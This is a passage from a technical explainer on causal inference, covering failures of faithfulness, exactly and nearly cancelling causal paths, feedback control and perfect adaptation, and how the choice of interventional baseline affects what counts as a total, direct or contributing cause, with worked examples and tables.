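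Let $A_j$ be the joint density when someone randomises $V_j$, divided by the density used to randomise it. By the truncated factorisation, $A_j$ is the product of $p(v_k \mid pa_k)$ over all variables except $V_j$. Multiplying $A_1$ to $A_d$ together includes each factor d − 1 times, so

$$\prod_j A_j = p(v_1, \dots, v_d)^{\,d-1}, \qquad p(v_j \mid pa_j) = \frac{p(v_1, \dots, v_d)}{A_j}.$$

The first equation gives the distribution without intervention, and the second gives the factor for each variable. By minimality, the parents of $V_j$ are exactly the other variables that its factor depends on. The single-variable experiments therefore determine the graph and all the factors, and hence the result of any joint intervention.

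In the hospital example, by contrast, only a joint intervention revealed that the mains mattered, because the generator there always runs when the mains fail. The combination of no mains and no generator therefore has probability zero. Peters and colleagues note that without positive densities, researchers may need simultaneous interventions such as double gene knockouts.

### Faithfulness

The coin example violates faithfulness because X and Y are independent and the graph does not imply that independence. *Shaking the causal tree* (2022) includes the result that faithfulness implies causal minimality, given the Markov condition, so one could assume faithfulness instead of minimality. If X has no parents, faithfulness guarantees that X affects Y, because a directed path always connects them, which makes them dependent under faithfulness, and setting X gives the same distribution of Y as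 observing X.

But if X has parents, faithfulness in the observational data does not guarantee a total effect. Suppose that half of patients have a severe form of a disease. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.7 in severe cases and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 in mild ones. Treating everybody gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, and treating nobody gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45.

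In the observational data, however, 60% of treated patients recover and 54% of untreated ones do. Each pair of variables among severity, treatment and recovery is dependent, both overall and when the third is held fixed. The data therefore contain no independences that the graph doesn't imply, so faithfulness holds even though treatment has no total effect. Treatment and recovery are independent only when somebody randomises the treatment. Assuming faithfulness for the randomised model as well would guarantee an effect, but that comes close to assuming that the effect exists.

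### Conditions and failures compared

"Excluded" in the table means the failure cannot explain a total effect of zero. The rows that mention strict pluses or minimality also assume independent noise terms, and those that mention minimality also assume that every combination of values has positive probability.

| Condition | Cancelling paths | Insensitive chain | Opposite effects on individuals | Backup |
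|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations, one directed path with non-zero coefficients | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Strictly increasing equations | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Weakly increasing equations | Excluded | Possible | Excluded | Possible if it always runs |
| A distributional plus on every arrow | Excluded | Possible | Possible | Possible if it always runs |
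| A strict plus on every arrow | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| X is a youngest parent of Y, with minimality | Excluded | Excluded | Possible | Excluded |
| X is a parent of Y, with minimality and weakly increasing equations | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

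## How likely cancellation is, and systems that regulate themselves

A researcher who can't verify any of these conditions might still assume that cancellation is too rare to matter. Most methods for inferring causal graphs from data rely on this assumption because they assume faithfulness, meaning that the only independences in the distribution are those the graph implies. According to *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025), both the methods that test for independences and the traditional methods that score whole graphs typically assume faithfulness.

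They need it because the Markov condition says which variables must be independent but never which must be dependent. Adding causal minimality helps only a little. As Zhang and Spirtes explain in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), for every possible ordering of the variables there is a graph that respects the ordering and satisfies both conditions. With faithfulness, the widely used PC algorithm can rule out most of these graphs:

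1. For each pair of variables, look for a set of other variables (possibly empty) given which the pair is independent. Join the pair with a line only if there is no such set.
2. Wherever U and W are both joined to V but not to each other, check the set that made U and W independent. If V is not in it, V is a collider, so point both arrows into V. If V is in it, V is not a collider.

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, imagines data in which weight and anxiety are unrelated to each other but each is related to high blood pressure. The algorithm first joins blood pressure to the other two, then makes it the collider. The resulting graph shows weight and anxiety as causes of high blood pressure, assuming that the data omit no common cause, such as social class. The same two steps applied to the drug example give the false graph in which the hormone is a collider.

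### Why exact cancellation has probability zero

Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003), Zhang and Spirtes credit the mathematical version of this argument to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines (1993) and to Meek (1995).

In a linear model, the total effect of X on Y is the sum, over all directed paths from X to Y, of the product of the coefficients along each path. It is therefore a polynomial in the coefficients of the arrows.

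1. P is not identically zero. Choose one directed path, set its coefficients to 1 and set all the others to 0. Every other directed path from X to Y uses at least one arrow that is not on the chosen path, so it contributes nothing, and P = 1.
2. Pick any coefficient t. No directed path uses an arrow twice, so P = At + B, where A and B are polynomials in the remaining coefficients.
3. Suppose A is not identically zero. Wherever A ≠ 0, exactly one value of t makes P zero, and a single point on a line has no length. These cases therefore add nothing to the volume of coefficients at which P = 0. The places where A = 0 also have zero volume, by the same argument applied to A, which has one coefficient fewer.
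4. If A is identically zero, then P = B, and the argument applies to B instead. Repeating this eventually leaves a non-zero constant, which never vanishes.

With two paths, P = ab + c, so cancellation requires c = −ab. The coefficients that satisfy this equation form a curved surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. If the coefficients come from any distribution with a density, the probability of cancellation is therefore zero.

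The same reasoning covers the rest of faithfulness. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, show that every conditional independence in a linear model with normal noise corresponds to a polynomial equation. For the three-variable graph with noise variances of 1, an independence that the graph does not imply occurs when one of these is zero:

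$$a, \quad b, \quad c, \quad ab + c, \quad bc - a, \quad a^2b + ac + b.$$

For example, bc = a makes X and M independent given Y. Finitely many such surfaces still have zero total volume, so faithfulness as a whole holds with probability one.

Meek's result does the same for discrete variables, with conditional probabilities in place of the coefficients. $P(Y=y \mid do(X:=x))$ is a polynomial in these probabilities, by the truncated factorisation. Blom and Mooij (2021) noted in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* that nobody had proved the result beyond these two classes of model.

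A proof about volume gives a probability only when combined with an assumption about where the coefficients come from. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares the argument to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a line on a dartboard. The dart will almost surely miss if nobody is aiming at the line. The argument's conclusion follows if each coefficient varies continuously even given the values of the others, a condition Weinberger cites from the philosopher Daniel Steel.

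Insensitive chains such as the dog bite don't fit this condition well, because they don't depend on exact probabilities. Zhang and Spirtes accept that the usual argument is unconvincing for these chains, since the failure seems to come from the choice of variables rather than from a coincidence.

### Near-cancellation

An effect doesn't have to be exactly zero to escape notice. Suppose a, b and c are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. For almost any value of ab, the total effect ab + c falls between −0.1 and 0.1 when c lies in an interval of length 0.2, out of a range of length 2. The probability is therefore almost exactly 0.1. (It is very slightly lower because the interval sticks out of the range when ab is close to 1 or −1.)

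Some of these effects are small because both paths are weak. But in about half of the cases, the direct coefficient c is at least 0.2 in size, so the path through M must have an opposing effect of at least 0.1. Roughly one model in twenty therefore has a small total effect because two appreciable effects nearly cancel.

If X and the noise terms have variance 1, a total effect of 0.1 gives a correlation of at most 0.1 between X and Y. A researcher needs about 800 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the 5% significance level, and about 80,000 for a correlation of 0.01. Papineau calls exact cancellation "an unlucky freak" but regards approximate cancellation as a real danger for anyone working with finite samples.

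More data will eventually reveal any effect that isn't exactly zero, but nobody can say in advance how much data is enough. Uhler and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Robins and others that the PC algorithm, among others, converges on the right answer for each faithful distribution but not at any guaranteed rate, because a faithful distribution can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. Zhang and Spirtes responded with a stronger assumption, *strong faithfulness*, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to exceed some threshold λ in size. (A partial correlation is the correlation between two variables after adjusting for a set of others.) This restores the guarantee, but the models it excludes now fill a positive volume.

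### Graphs with more variables

Uhler and colleagues estimated that volume by drawing coefficients uniformly from [−1, 1] for 10,000 random graphs per setting. They counted the graphs in which at least one partial correlation fell below the threshold λ without being forced to zero. For graphs with ten variables, each joined to two others on average, the share was nearly 100% at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001.

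They also proved lower bounds for particular shapes of graph. At λ = 0.01, their formulas give at least these shares of models that violate strong faithfulness:

| Shape of the graph | 5 variables | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with all arrows leading away from one variable | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Single loop, ignoring the direction of the arrows | 10% | 37% | 85% |
| One first cause, one final effect, and all the others between them | 14% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

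These figures are alarming for the PC algorithm, but the risk that a given X has almost no total effect on a given Y is much lower than these failure rates. A model counts as a failure if even one partial correlation is too small, among all pairs of variables and all adjustment sets, and the number of adjustment sets roughly doubles with each extra variable. A model can also fail because an arrow is weak, without any cancellation. In a tree, there is at most one path between any two variables, so nothing can cancel and every failure is due to weak arrows.

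Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulation with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value, which helps to separate failures caused by weak arrows from those caused by cancellation. This greatly reduced the share of failures in trees and reduced it less in single loops. It made hardly any difference in the third shape, where many paths run from the first cause to the final effect, so strong arrows do little to prevent failures in a densely connected graph.

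All of this assumes uniformly distributed coefficients. Uhler and colleagues point out that a distribution with more weight near zero would produce more failures, and one with more weight near −1 and 1 would produce fewer.

### Weaker assumptions and tests

Zhang and Spirtes call a failure of faithfulness detectable if the distribution isn't faithful to any graph, because a researcher who assumes the Markov condition can then conclude that faithfulness has failed. The dog bite is an example. The bite and the explosion are independent both overall and among cases with the same button press. A chain would imply only the second independence and a collider only the first, so the distribution is faithful to neither graph.

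The pill's cancelling effects can't be detected from data on only the pill, pregnancy and thrombosis, because the graph with pregnancy as a collider is faithful to those data. Suppose the researcher also measures the clotting chemical through which the pill acts on the blood. The pill and thrombosis are independent both unconditionally and given pregnancy and the chemical together. Pregnancy is therefore in the second separating set but not in the first, which is empty, and this can't happen under faithfulness. The ordinary PC algorithm stops at the empty set and wrongly makes pregnancy a collider. A modified version, Conservative PC, checks the other sets and leaves pregnancy's edges undirected.

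Zhang and Spirtes also proved, according to Weinberger, that every failure is detectable unless it involves three variables that are all joined to one another, as in the drug example. Several weaker substitutes for faithfulness still exclude cancellation in such a triangle. One is the assumption that the true graph has the fewest arrows of all the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) describes this assumption as strictly weaker than faithfulness when there are no hidden variables, though possibly not when there are. It doesn't help in the drug example, because the true graph has three arrows and the false collider graph has two.

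Other recent work allows for variables that matter only in combination, as X and the coin do in the exclusive-or. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) searches for families of graphs that satisfy these weaker assumptions. Weaker assumptions leave more ambiguity about the graph. For the exclusive-or with some noise, one version permits any of the three variables to be the collider.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) argues that there is no principled way to choose among the alternative assumptions. For example, one could require the graph to account for every zero covariance instead of every independence. These requirements are equivalent for normal variables but not in general, and a method that relies on the wrong one will return the wrong graph.

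Researchers usually search observational data for independences first, then use interventions only to settle arrow directions that are still unknown. By then, a cancellation may already have removed a true arrow. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, propose starting from experiments instead. They prove that surgical interventions can identify the graph under a milder assumption that allows cancellations. This is the natural remedy for the drug example, but researchers must be able to experiment on the system.

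Developers can also test how badly cancellation affects their methods. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer graphs from time series, includes pairs of paths that cancel more closely at each of five severity levels.

### Coefficients that somebody or something matches

Another objection to the probability argument is that coefficients may not be independent draws. Weinberger attributes one version to Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover, who argued that policymakers sometimes want paths to cancel. In an example from Steel, a city improves its roads, knowing that people will drive faster and more of them will die. It therefore hires just enough police to offset the increase, so the improvements end up unrelated to the death rate.

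Steel replied that the city can achieve the cancellation it wants only if it can move the coefficients towards the necessary values and nothing else pushes them away at random. This seems right about exact cancellation, but a competent city could still come close.

Natural selection can match coefficients so that paths cancel. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares the probability argument to a proof about rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the number line is almost certain to be irrational, but people use rational numbers all the time because they don't pick their numbers at random. Likewise, biologists study organisms that survived, and many survived because their internal processes balance.

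Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and their muscle cells have two ion pumps that together keep the salinity inside the cell steady. Andersen concludes that external and internal salinity are independent over the range the slugs normally encounter, even though several causal routes connect them.

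The evidence for exact independence is weaker than this suggests. In a passage that Andersen quotes, the biologists who studied the pumps report that the concentrations of both ions fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water, so the pumps evidently reduce the effect of the surrounding water but don't eliminate it. Andersen answers this kind of objection by arguing that a near-cancellation misleads researchers just as much if they don't already know the graph. Timing can produce the same problem. If a process recovers within 50 milliseconds of a disturbance, an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will usually miss the response.

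Weinberger has the most developed reply to the arguments from design and selection, which is that whatever makes the coefficients match belongs in the graph. In the road example, the strength of the effect on deaths influences how many police the city hires, so it is a common cause of speeding and deaths. In the slug example, the coefficients jointly determine survival, so studying only living slugs selects on a common effect. The usual rules of causal modelling require researchers to include common causes and avoid such selection. Once the graph covers cities that did nothing and slugs that died, the paths no longer cancel for everyone, and faithfulness holds.

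This is a good defence of faithfulness as a rule for choosing graphs, but a cause whose paths cancel still has no overall effect. Weinberger grants that faithfulness still fails in the original population. In the city that hired the police, improving the roads doesn't change the death rate. For cancellations that nobody arranged, Weinberger argues that a faithful graph is still preferable because its structure alone predicts the independences, while an unfaithful graph predicts them only if its coefficients have special values. Weinberger doesn't present this as evidence that cancellation is rare.

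Weinberger also considers a city that improves its roads, sees deaths rise, and, without calculating anything, keeps hiring police until the death rate returns to its old level. Weinberger agrees that the road improvements and the eventual death rate are then independent, but doesn't count this as a cancellation of two paths, because the city is using feedback, which doesn't require matched coefficients.

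### A thermostat

A thermostat is the simplest case. Let T be the difference between a room's temperature and the set temperature, in degrees. Let D be a disturbance that warms the room (or cools it, if D is negative), and let F be the heating, measured from its usual level. With time in hours and invented numbers, suppose that

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = D + F - T, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = -kT.$$

The first equation includes −T because a warmer room loses heat faster. The second equation describes the thermostat, which keeps turning the heating up while the room is too cold and down while it is too warm, at a speed set by the positive number k.

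At equilibrium neither T nor F is changing. The second equation then gives T = 0, and the first gives F = −D. The room does reach this equilibrium, because the two equations combine into

$$\frac{d^2T}{dt^2} + \frac{dT}{dt} + kT = 0,$$

and every solution of this dies away when k is positive. The long-run temperature is therefore the same for every D and every k above 0. Better insulation or a stronger heater wouldn't change it either. If the first equation were dT/dt = D + gF − hT, with g and h positive, the equilibrium would still be T = 0, with F = −D/g.

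Two paths cancel only if their coefficients satisfy c = −ab exactly, whereas the thermostat removes the long-run effect of D whatever the coefficients are. The proof that cancellation has probability zero relied on a graph without loops, in which some choice of coefficients gives a non-zero effect. It doesn't apply to the thermostat, because the temperature and the heating affect each other.

D does affect the temperature for a while. Suppose somebody opens a window at time 0, so that D drops from 0 to −4, and let k be 1/4. The solution is $T = -4t\,e^{-t/2}$. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone keeps the heating at its usual level instead.

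| Hours after the window opens | T with the thermostat on | Heating F | T with F fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 1.1 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −1.6 | 2.9 | −4.0 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 3.8 | −4.0 |
| 20 | −0.004 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

Fixing the heating at any value f replaces the second equation, so the first gives an equilibrium of T = D + f. Each one-unit increase in D then raises the temperature by one degree. D therefore has a dormant long-run effect on T, which appears when someone also sets F.

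At any given hour after the window opens, the effect is small but not zero, so the thermostat is consistent with the probability argument. If we divide time into short steps and treat the temperature at each step as a separate variable, the graph has no loops, and an exact cancellation at a chosen moment would be a coincidence. (With k above 1/4, the temperature overshoots and the effect passes through zero at isolated moments.) But after 20 hours the effect is 0.004 degrees, which is too small for a household thermometer to register. A working thermostat normally produces this near-cancellation, which would be a coincidence if the coefficients were random.

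Real controllers may not cancel a disturbance completely. If the heater could add at most 3 units, the open window would leave the room one degree too cold. A simpler device that sets F = −KT, so that heating depends only on the current temperature, leaves T = D/(1 + K) at equilibrium. With K = 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains. The long-run effect vanishes only because the thermostat in the equations keeps adjusting the heat until no deviation remains.

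### Correlations in a controlled system

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate faithfulness as a matter of course, since their function is to stop disturbances from affecting some variable. In the first of several simulations, the controlled variable is the sum of the disturbance and the controller's output, and the output changes at a rate proportional to the error, as in the thermostat. The disturbance varied over about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond. Using T, D and F for the corresponding variables, the correlations over 1,000 seconds were as follows:

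| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| D and T | Direct | 0.043 |
| F and T | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D and F | Only through T | −0.999 |

Kennaway judged any correlation below about 0.05 indistinguishable from zero in these runs. The only visible correlation is therefore between the two variables that have no direct connection. They are connected through a third variable, which correlates with neither.

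The zero between F and T has a neat explanation. T is proportional to the rate of change of F, and a variable that stays within bounds is uncorrelated in the long run with its own rate of change. This is because

$$\int_0^\tau F\,\frac{dF}{dt}\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(\tau)^2 - F(0)^2\big),$$

which stays bounded as the duration τ grows, so its average over time shrinks to nothing.

However, D affects T in this simulation even though their correlation at the same moment is zero. Nothing else disturbs the system, so D causes all the variation in T. The controller reduced that variation to about 1/23 of the variation in D, and because the equations are linear, doubling D would double the variation in T. The simulation shows that correlations can be a very poor guide to the graph of a controlled system. The example of a directed path without a lasting effect is instead the thermostat's equilibrium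 under a constant disturbance.

Zhang and Spirtes had already discussed a thermostat for which switching the furnace on at one time makes no difference to the temperature much later. They treat the state at each time as a separate variable and class the failure of faithfulness as detectable. Andersen objects in a footnote that the slug's ion pumps lack the triangular shape that their method can detect. This reverses their result, which is that failures can escape detection in triangles. Kennaway's stronger objection is that the data from each simulated controller are faithful to some graph, though never to the true one, so checking whether a distribution has a faithful graph would not reveal the failure. But these graphs contain loops, which Zhang and Spirtes exclude, so the simulations limit the scope of their theorem without contradicting it.

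Weinberger's strategy of enlarging the graph would work for a thermostat if the data included times when it was switched off. A variable for whether the thermostat is on would then explain why the disturbance sometimes affects the room's temperature. The strategy is harder to apply to body temperature because nobody can switch off the body's regulation as easily.

Kennaway describes a method for detecting controllers, called the Test for the Controlled Variable. If a disturbance ought to affect a variable for known physical reasons, but the variable hardly moves, an experimenter should suspect a controller and look for something else that changes to oppose the disturbance. In the room with the open window, this would be the heating.

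Setting the controlled variable itself is harder. Someone who tries to warm a room by putting a candle beside the thermostat will cool the rest of the room, because the thermostat senses the candle's heat and turns the heating down.

### Perfect adaptation

The thermostat is an example of what biologists call *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds temporarily to a lasting change in an input and then returns to its original value. Blom and Mooij illustrate it with a bathtub whose tap is running. Enlarging the drain makes water flow out faster at first. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure, until the outflow equals the inflow again. The larger drain permanently lowers the water level but does not permanently change the outflow rate.

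Their biological example is a model of a viral infection. Let X be the rate at which the body produces cells that the virus can infect, C the number of uninfected cells, Y the number of infected cells and M the strength of the immune response. With invented numbers, the equations are

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = X - 0.1C - 0.01CY$$
$$\frac{dY}{dt} = (0.01C - 0.5 - 0.1M)\,Y$$
$$\frac{dM}{dt} = (0.01Y - 0.1)\,M.$$

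As long as there is an immune response, it stops changing only when 0.01Y = 0.1, so Y is 10 at equilibrium whatever X is. The other two equations then determine C and M.

| Intervention | Uninfected cells C | Infected cells Y | Immune response M |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X:=20) | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| do(X:=40) | 200 | 10 | 15 |
| do(X:=40, M:=5) | 100 | 30 | 5 |

Doubling the supply of vulnerable cells, X, triples the immune response and leaves the number of infected cells unchanged. If someone holds the immune response at 5, the same doubling triples the number of infected cells. This adaptation also fails when X is below 10, because too few cells become infected to sustain an immune response. The response dies out, and the number of infected cells then depends on X.

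Feedback is not the only way to adapt. Blom and Mooij cite an exhaustive search by Ma and others of biochemical networks with three components, which found two main designs that adapt robustly. One uses negative feedback. In the other, the input affects the output along two opposing paths. A simplified version shows why such paths need no tuning. Let

$$M := aXN_M, \qquad Y := \frac{XN_Y}{M},$$

where all the quantities are positive. Substituting gives $Y = N_Y/(aN_M)$, which doesn't contain X, for any positive a. Taking logarithms turns this into a linear model in which X and M affect Y with coefficients 1 and −1. Those coefficients match exactly, but they are exponents that come from the form of the mechanism, and there is no reason to think of nature as drawing them from a continuous range.

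Perfect adaptation can also reverse the arrows that an algorithm infers. Suppose that thermostats in different rooms have different sensor errors S, so each room settles at T = S, and that each room has an unmeasured heat source L, so its heating settles at F = S − D − L. If S, D and L are independent, then among settled rooms the disturbance D is independent of the temperature T, and both are related to the heating F. The PC algorithm would therefore infer D → F ← T. This graph correctly implies that D has no lasting effect on T, but wrongly implies that setting the heating wouldn't change the temperature.

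Blom and Mooij suspect that something similar happens in cells. They study a chain of proteins called RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK, in which each activates the next and ERK in turn inhibits RAS. When the reactions that activate and deactivate ERK are saturated in their model, a lasting change in the stimulus permanently changes the level of active ERK, while RAS, RAF and MEK, through which the signal travels, all return to their old levels. An algorithm applied to equilibrium data from the model can infer that MEK causes RAF, the reverse of the textbook order.

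Blom and Mooij compared the model with a well-known single-cell dataset. Under the plain chain RAF → MEK → ERK, a drug that blocks MEK's activity should affect only ERK. In the data, active RAF and active MEK both rose, as the model with feedback predicts. But neither the feedback model nor the plain chain explains why MEK and ERK are unrelated in these data (p = 0.35 for the test of independence). They do not claim that their model is realistic, and they add that a model with so many parameters can easily match a few observations, so the data are suggestive at best.

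The surest way to find perfect adaptation is to change the input and record what happens before the system settles. When that isn't possible, Blom and Mooij use the equations to draw one graph for the period of change and another for the equilibrium. If the input has a directed path to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, they infer that the variable responds and then adapts. They assume that a path in the first graph produces at least a temporary response, which they describe as a form of faithfulness. They conjecture that this assumption holds for almost all parameter values in a large class of systems, but they have not proved it.

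## Which interventional comparison decides what counts as a cause

Opening a window has no lasting effect on the temperature of a room with a good thermostat, but it would if somebody held the heating output constant. Whether opening the window counts as a cause of the long-run temperature therefore depends on which interventions we compare. Woodward addresses this by defining several kinds of cause, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes.

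### Total, direct and contributing causes

X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y or its distribution. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y or its distribution while other interventions hold all the remaining variables fixed. If the effects along two paths cancel in a linear model, X can be a direct cause of Y without being a total cause. Both claims can be true because they concern the results of different experiments.

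Woodward extends the idea of a direct cause to longer routes. X is a contributing cause of Y along a route if each variable on the route is a direct cause of the next, and some intervention on X changes Y when other interventions hold the variables that are not on the route at suitable values.

The contraceptive pill shows why this third concept is useful. Suppose researchers measure the blood chemical through which the pill promotes thrombosis, and only the pill produces it. Let C be 1 for women who have the chemical and 0 for others, and let M be 1 for women who become pregnant and 0 for others. With the earlier invented numbers, the risk per thousand is 1 + 0.8C + 5M. The pill is no longer a direct cause of thrombosis, because it makes no difference to the risk once both C and M are fixed. But it is a contributing cause along both routes. With pregnancy fixed, the pill adds 0.8 to the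 risk, and with the chemical fixed at 0, it lowers the risk from 2 to 1.2 by preventing pregnancies.

We can isolate the route through pregnancy in this way only if the model includes the chemical. Without it, the other route would be a single arrow with no variable on it to hold fixed.

The table applies the three concepts to an example of each way in which a path can fail to produce a total effect.

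| Example | Variables in the model | Direct cause | Contributing cause | Total cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling paths | Pill, pregnancy, thrombosis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancelling paths | Pill, chemical, pregnancy, thrombosis | No | Yes | No |
| Insensitive chain | Lamp setting, brightness, sensor reading | No | No | No |
| Opposite effects on individuals | Guess, fair coin, win | Yes | Yes | No |
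| Opposite effects on individuals | Guess, win | No | No | No |
| Backup | Mains, generator, lights | Yes | Yes | No |

Adding or removing other variables can change whether X is a direct or contributing cause of Y, as the pill and the coin show, but not whether X is a total cause, because that depends only on the distribution of Y when somebody sets X. Total causes are therefore the right concept for someone who can set X and nothing else. An engineer who might also have to switch off the generator needs to know about contributing causes.

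None of these concepts measures the size of an effect. Weinberger notes that X must be a direct cause of Y if it has a direct effect on Y, but that X can be a direct cause without having a direct effect. For example, the hospital's mains supply is a direct cause of the lights being on, but restoring the mains has no direct effect on the lights if the generator is already running and stays on.

### Changed from what?

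Whether an intervention on X changes Y can depend on the comparison. We can compare Y under two settings of X, as in the definition of a total effect, or compare Y under one setting with Y in the undisturbed system.

Let H be a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and let

$$X := H, \qquad Y := X \oplus H.$$

X and H always match when nobody intervenes, so Y is always 0. Setting X cuts its link with H, so they then match only half the time.

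| Intervention | Y if H = 0 | Y if H = 1 | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(X:=0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| do(X:=1) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Setting X to 0 and setting it to 1 give the same distribution of Y, so X has no total effect on Y. But the probability that Y = 1 is 0 without intervention, and either intervention raises it to 1/2.

If two settings of X give different distributions of Y, at least one of them must differ from the undisturbed distribution. So any effect found by comparing two settings also counts as an effect when each setting is compared with the undisturbed distribution, though the converse doesn't always hold.

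If X and Y have no common cause, the comparisons agree, because the undisturbed distribution of Y is then an average of its distributions under each setting of X, weighted by how often each value of X occurs. If every setting gives the same distribution, the average is that same distribution.

They also agree if X has no effect on any individual. Someone whose X is already 1 would have the same Y if X were set to 1. If setting X to 0 would also give them that Y, no intervention on X can change the distribution of Y. In linear models, for example, a total effect of zero means that X has no total effect on anyone's Y, so the choice of baseline doesn't matter even when X and Y share a cause.

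The ambiguity is easy to miss partly because, for a single individual, leaving X alone is equivalent to setting it to the value it already has, so the undisturbed system is one of the settings. In a population where X varies, no single setting corresponds to leaving it alone.

### Where the proof fails

Peters and colleagues say that X has a total effect on Y if the two are dependent under some randomisation of X. They then list three statements as equivalent to this:

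- Two settings of X give different distributions of Y.
- Some setting of X gives a distribution of Y that differs from the undisturbed one.
- X and Y are dependent under every randomisation that gives all values of X a chance.

In the coin example, only the statement about the undisturbed distribution is true. However someone randomises X, Y is a fair coin toss independent of X.

The mistake is in the part of the proof that starts from the absence of a total effect and tries to show that every setting gives the undisturbed distribution. Peters and colleagues consider an experiment that randomises X using the same distribution that X has when nobody intervenes. They state that Y keeps its undisturbed distribution in this experiment. But the randomisation preserves only how often each value of X occurs, not which individuals have it. If H is the common cause, then

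$$P(y) = \sum_{h,x} p(h)\,p(x \mid h)\,p(y \mid x,h)$$

when nobody intervenes, whereas the experiment gives

$$\sum_{h,x} p(h)\,p(x)\,p(y \mid x,h).$$

The two are equal if X is independent of H, but not in general. In the coin example, setting X with a second fair coin would leave the distribution of X unchanged but raise the probability that Y = 1 from 0 to 1/2.

The other equivalences hold for discrete variables. An effect still requires a directed path, because the earlier substitution argument works for either baseline.

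Peters and colleagues later make the difference between the baselines easy to see by adding a variable I to the model for the state of the intervention. When I is "idle", X follows its usual equation; otherwise, X takes the value of I. Asking whether interventions affect Y then means asking whether Y depends on I. In the coin example, Y depends on I, but only because of the idle state. When somebody intervenes, it makes no difference to Y whether I is 0 or 1.

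### Which baseline to use

The baselines can disagree in less contrived cases too. In the earlier treatment example, doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment helps severe cases and harms mild ones, and these effects cancel out overall, so treating everybody and treating nobody both give a recovery rate of 45%. When doctors choose whom to treat, 57% recover.

A hospital that has to treat either everyone or no one can ignore recovery when choosing between the two, because the recovery rate would be the same. But if its doctors currently decide whom to treat, replacing their decisions with either rule would lower the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

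That loss also shows that the treatment affects individuals. As in the earlier comparison of a trial with people's own choices, the gaps put lower bounds on the share of patients affected. Treatment helps at least 12% of patients and would harm at least another 12%. A trial that compared only the two rules would detect neither group.

The undisturbed baseline therefore detects something real, but it combines the effect of X's value with the effect of breaking X's link to its causes, so it is an awkward definition of what X causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Menzies and Huw Price used this baseline in a 1993 theory of causation. On their account, A causes B if B is more probable when somebody freely brings A about than it is unconditionally. In the coin example, freely setting X to 0 raises the probability that Y = 1, and so does freely setting X to 1. Both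 would count as causes of Y = 1, even though it makes no difference which one we choose.

Comparing two settings of X avoids this. In the equation Y := aX + N, moving X from x′ to x changes Y by a(x − x′), which isolates the contribution of X. The encyclopedia entry favours this way of defining an effect and notes that the statistician Donald Rubin effectively used it in 1974. Weinberger also uses it.

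Causal spaces, the framework that takes interventional distributions as its starting point, use the undisturbed baseline. In the terminology of Park and colleagues, X has an active effect in the coin example despite having no total effect. Park and Zhou draw attention to the fact that their definition of an active effect has no control setting. They illustrate it with invented figures for travel insurance that costs 30 Swiss francs and covers an accident that would otherwise cost 1,000:

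| Situation | Probability of paying 1,000 francs | Average payment in francs |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers choose | 0.625% | 21.55 |
| Everyone must buy insurance | 0 | 30 |
| Nobody can buy insurance | 1.5% | 15 |

Compulsory insurance raises the average payment by 8.45 francs relative to the present arrangement, but by 15 francs relative to a ban. The 8.45 francs would matter to a government considering compulsory insurance, but it depends on how many travellers already buy insurance and which ones do.

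Park and Zhou also show how to recover the usual comparison by first applying the control setting, treating the result as a new undisturbed system, and then applying the other setting. In the coin example, this removes the active effect because setting X to 0 has already broken the link between X and H.

### Drawing arrows from experiments

A researcher who doesn't know the graph can try to discover it by setting each variable in turn and drawing an arrow from it to every variable that changes. Biologists do this with networks of genes. In *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology*, Waldorp, Kossakowski and van der Maas (2021) consider whether psychologists could do the same with attitudes. They call the result a perturbation graph and look for changes by comparing each intervention with observation.

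An arrow in a perturbation graph can represent a longer path, and a direct arrow can be missing because of cancellation:

| Model | True arrows | Arrows in the perturbation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain | X → M, M → Y | X → M, M → Y, X → Y |
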